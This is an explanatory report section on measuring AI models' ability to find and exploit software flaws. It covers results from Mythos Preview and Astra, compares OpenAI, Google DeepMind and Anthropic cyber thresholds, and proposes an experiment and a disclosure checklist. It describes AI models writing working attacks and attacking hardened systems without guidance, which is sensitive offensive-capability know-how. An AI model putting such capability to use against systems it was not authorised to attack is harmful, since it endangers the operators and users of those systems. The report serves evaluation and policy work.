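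Carlini and colleagues give more detail about a separate exercise with flaws that were already public. They gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws, from which it picked 40 that looked exploitable. It wrote working attacks for more than half of those, and the team selected two to describe. If they had reported only those two, a reader could not tell whether the model had succeeded in two attempts out of two or two out of a hundred. They also report that, after several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, the model had found many flaws that an attacker could trigger from another machine but could not turn any of them into a successful remote attack.

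### How the laboratories set their thresholds

AI companies use capability thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical level also needs them during development. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, sets one cyber threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but not for cyberattacks. The table compares the three frameworks and includes OpenAI's description of its High level.

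| Threshold | What a model must be able to do | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Critical | Develop working zero-day attacks of every severity against many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal | Autonomy |
| OpenAI, High | Develop working remote zero-day attacks against well-defended systems, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions | Capability or uplift |
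| Google DeepMind, Cyber uplift level 1 | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add to the expected harm on a severe scale | Uplift |
| Anthropic | No cyber threshold | |

The wording matters because the same discovery can count differently under each policy. If an expert finds ten times as many flaws with a model's help, that is a large uplift, which is directly relevant to Google's threshold. The same result would be little evidence of reaching OpenAI's Critical level unless the model could also do the work without the expert.

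OpenAI has described its Critical level in two slightly different ways. The formal threshold requires attacks "without human intervention", while OpenAI says in its summary that Astra can work "without a person guiding each step". An attack in which an expert stepped in once a day would fit the summary but not the formal threshold. Both descriptions still allow a person to name the target. None of the cyber thresholds in the table covers how well a model chooses targets.

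OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced in August that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, after rating GPT-5.6 Sol and other earlier models no higher than High. By September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. The unguided trial is good evidence that Astra can attack hardened systems alone, but it had only two targets, so the rating also relies on benchmarks and other tests.

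Irregular's outside tests had more mixed results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes the company's FrontierCyber tests, which set goals on real software and hardware, with no planted flaws and no prescribed route. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The results may differ from those of OpenAI's trial partly because Irregular's test environments had no access to the public internet. Irregular and OpenAI may also have meant different things by "hardened".

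Google measures uplift against a world without generative AI, so a model can reach the threshold even if attackers could get the same help from a rival's model. Google considers rival models later, when it decides whether a release is acceptable. Its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons refers to actors with low to medium resources, but its cyber threshold does not specify whose uplift counts, so it is unclear whether a large benefit to experts would count as much as a large benefit to novices.

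Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, but the company initially limited Mythos Preview to selected partners and open-source developers because of the model's cyber abilities. Outsiders have no published threshold against which to judge such decisions. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI does refer to a capacity for autonomous action, so it could apply to some agents that attack without instructions.

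These policies also change often. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its framework, though the Astra system card still used the existing Critical threshold in September.

### An experiment that would separate the contributions

Having experts and models pick projects would show which of them chooses better. To separate the choice of region from the choice of hypothesis, researchers would have to keep the projects fixed and let either an expert or an agent make each choice.

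Researchers could start with 40 programs, each containing a serious flaw that its maintainers know about but have not published. Neither the experts nor the model should be able to know the flaws beforehand. For each program, an expert and an agent would separately choose a region of the same size, perhaps 2% of the code. Each would then write one hypothesis for each region, without knowing who had chosen which. The regions have to be chosen before the hypotheses are written, because an agent assigned to the settings page cannot use a hypothesis about login code.

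This gives four combinations for every program. New agents with the same model, harness and budget would search each combination five times, for 800 runs in total. At $20 a run, the searches would cost $16,000, less than the upper limit for the OpenBSD search. Reviewers would check every report without knowing which combination produced it, and would give credit for any real flaw, including ones the maintainers had not known about. The experts would log the time they spent on each choice.

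Suppose the share of runs that found a real flaw came out like this:

| | Agent's hypothesis | Expert's hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's region | 20% | 30% |
| Expert's region | 35% | 60% |

Having the expert choose the region raises success by 15 percentage points when the agent forms the hypothesis and by 30 when the expert does, an average of 22.5. Having the expert form the hypothesis adds 10 points in a region the agent chose and 25 in one the expert chose, an average of 17.5. The expert's two choices together add 40 points, which is more than the sum of the 15 and 10 they add separately.

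Expert time has a price, so the comparison should also show what the same money would buy in extra runs. If the expert spent four hours on a program at $60 an hour, the $240 would pay for 12 more runs. With independent runs, the chance of at least one success would be:

- agent's choices, 5 runs: 1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%
- agent's choices, 17 runs: 1 − 0.8^17 ≈ 98%
- expert's choices, 5 runs: 1 − 0.4^5 ≈ 99%

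On these figures, an expert who triples the success rate per run helps hardly more than the extra runs do. The expert would probably help more than the figures suggest, because some flaws are hard for a model to find even with many runs. Researchers could check this by running the 12 additional searches.

The study would need several experts, perhaps ten with four programs each, so that the result did not depend on one person's talent. Adding programs would be more useful than adding runs on the same programs. To measure uplift, researchers could have experts and novices search comparable programs with and without the model.

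### What a discovery report should disclose

Few companies will run that experiment for every discovery, but they could publish enough for readers to judge who contributed what. A useful report would include:

- who chose the project, why, and how many other projects they searched
- the exact prompt, and any directory, file or suspicion supplied by a person or by the harness
- the model version, the end date of its training data, and which tools and safeguards were active
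- the number of runs, their total cost, and how many found nothing
- every human message after the start, including corrections to the target
- the hours people spent on preparation, guidance and checking, and how experienced they were
- the number of findings, how many people checked, how they chose which to check, and how many proved real
- how the company selected the discoveries it describes
- the results of any comparison without the expert's guidance or with a different model

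Companies can disclose most of this without explaining how an attack works. OpenAI withheld the names of the browser and the operating system in its Astra trial, but published the limits on the experts, the number of subagents and the hours taken. It did not give the cost or the number of failed attempts. Carlini and colleagues gave the number of runs and their cost for OpenBSD, but not the hours people spent on the search. If the prompt would reveal an unpatched flaw, a company could publish the prompt after the fix.
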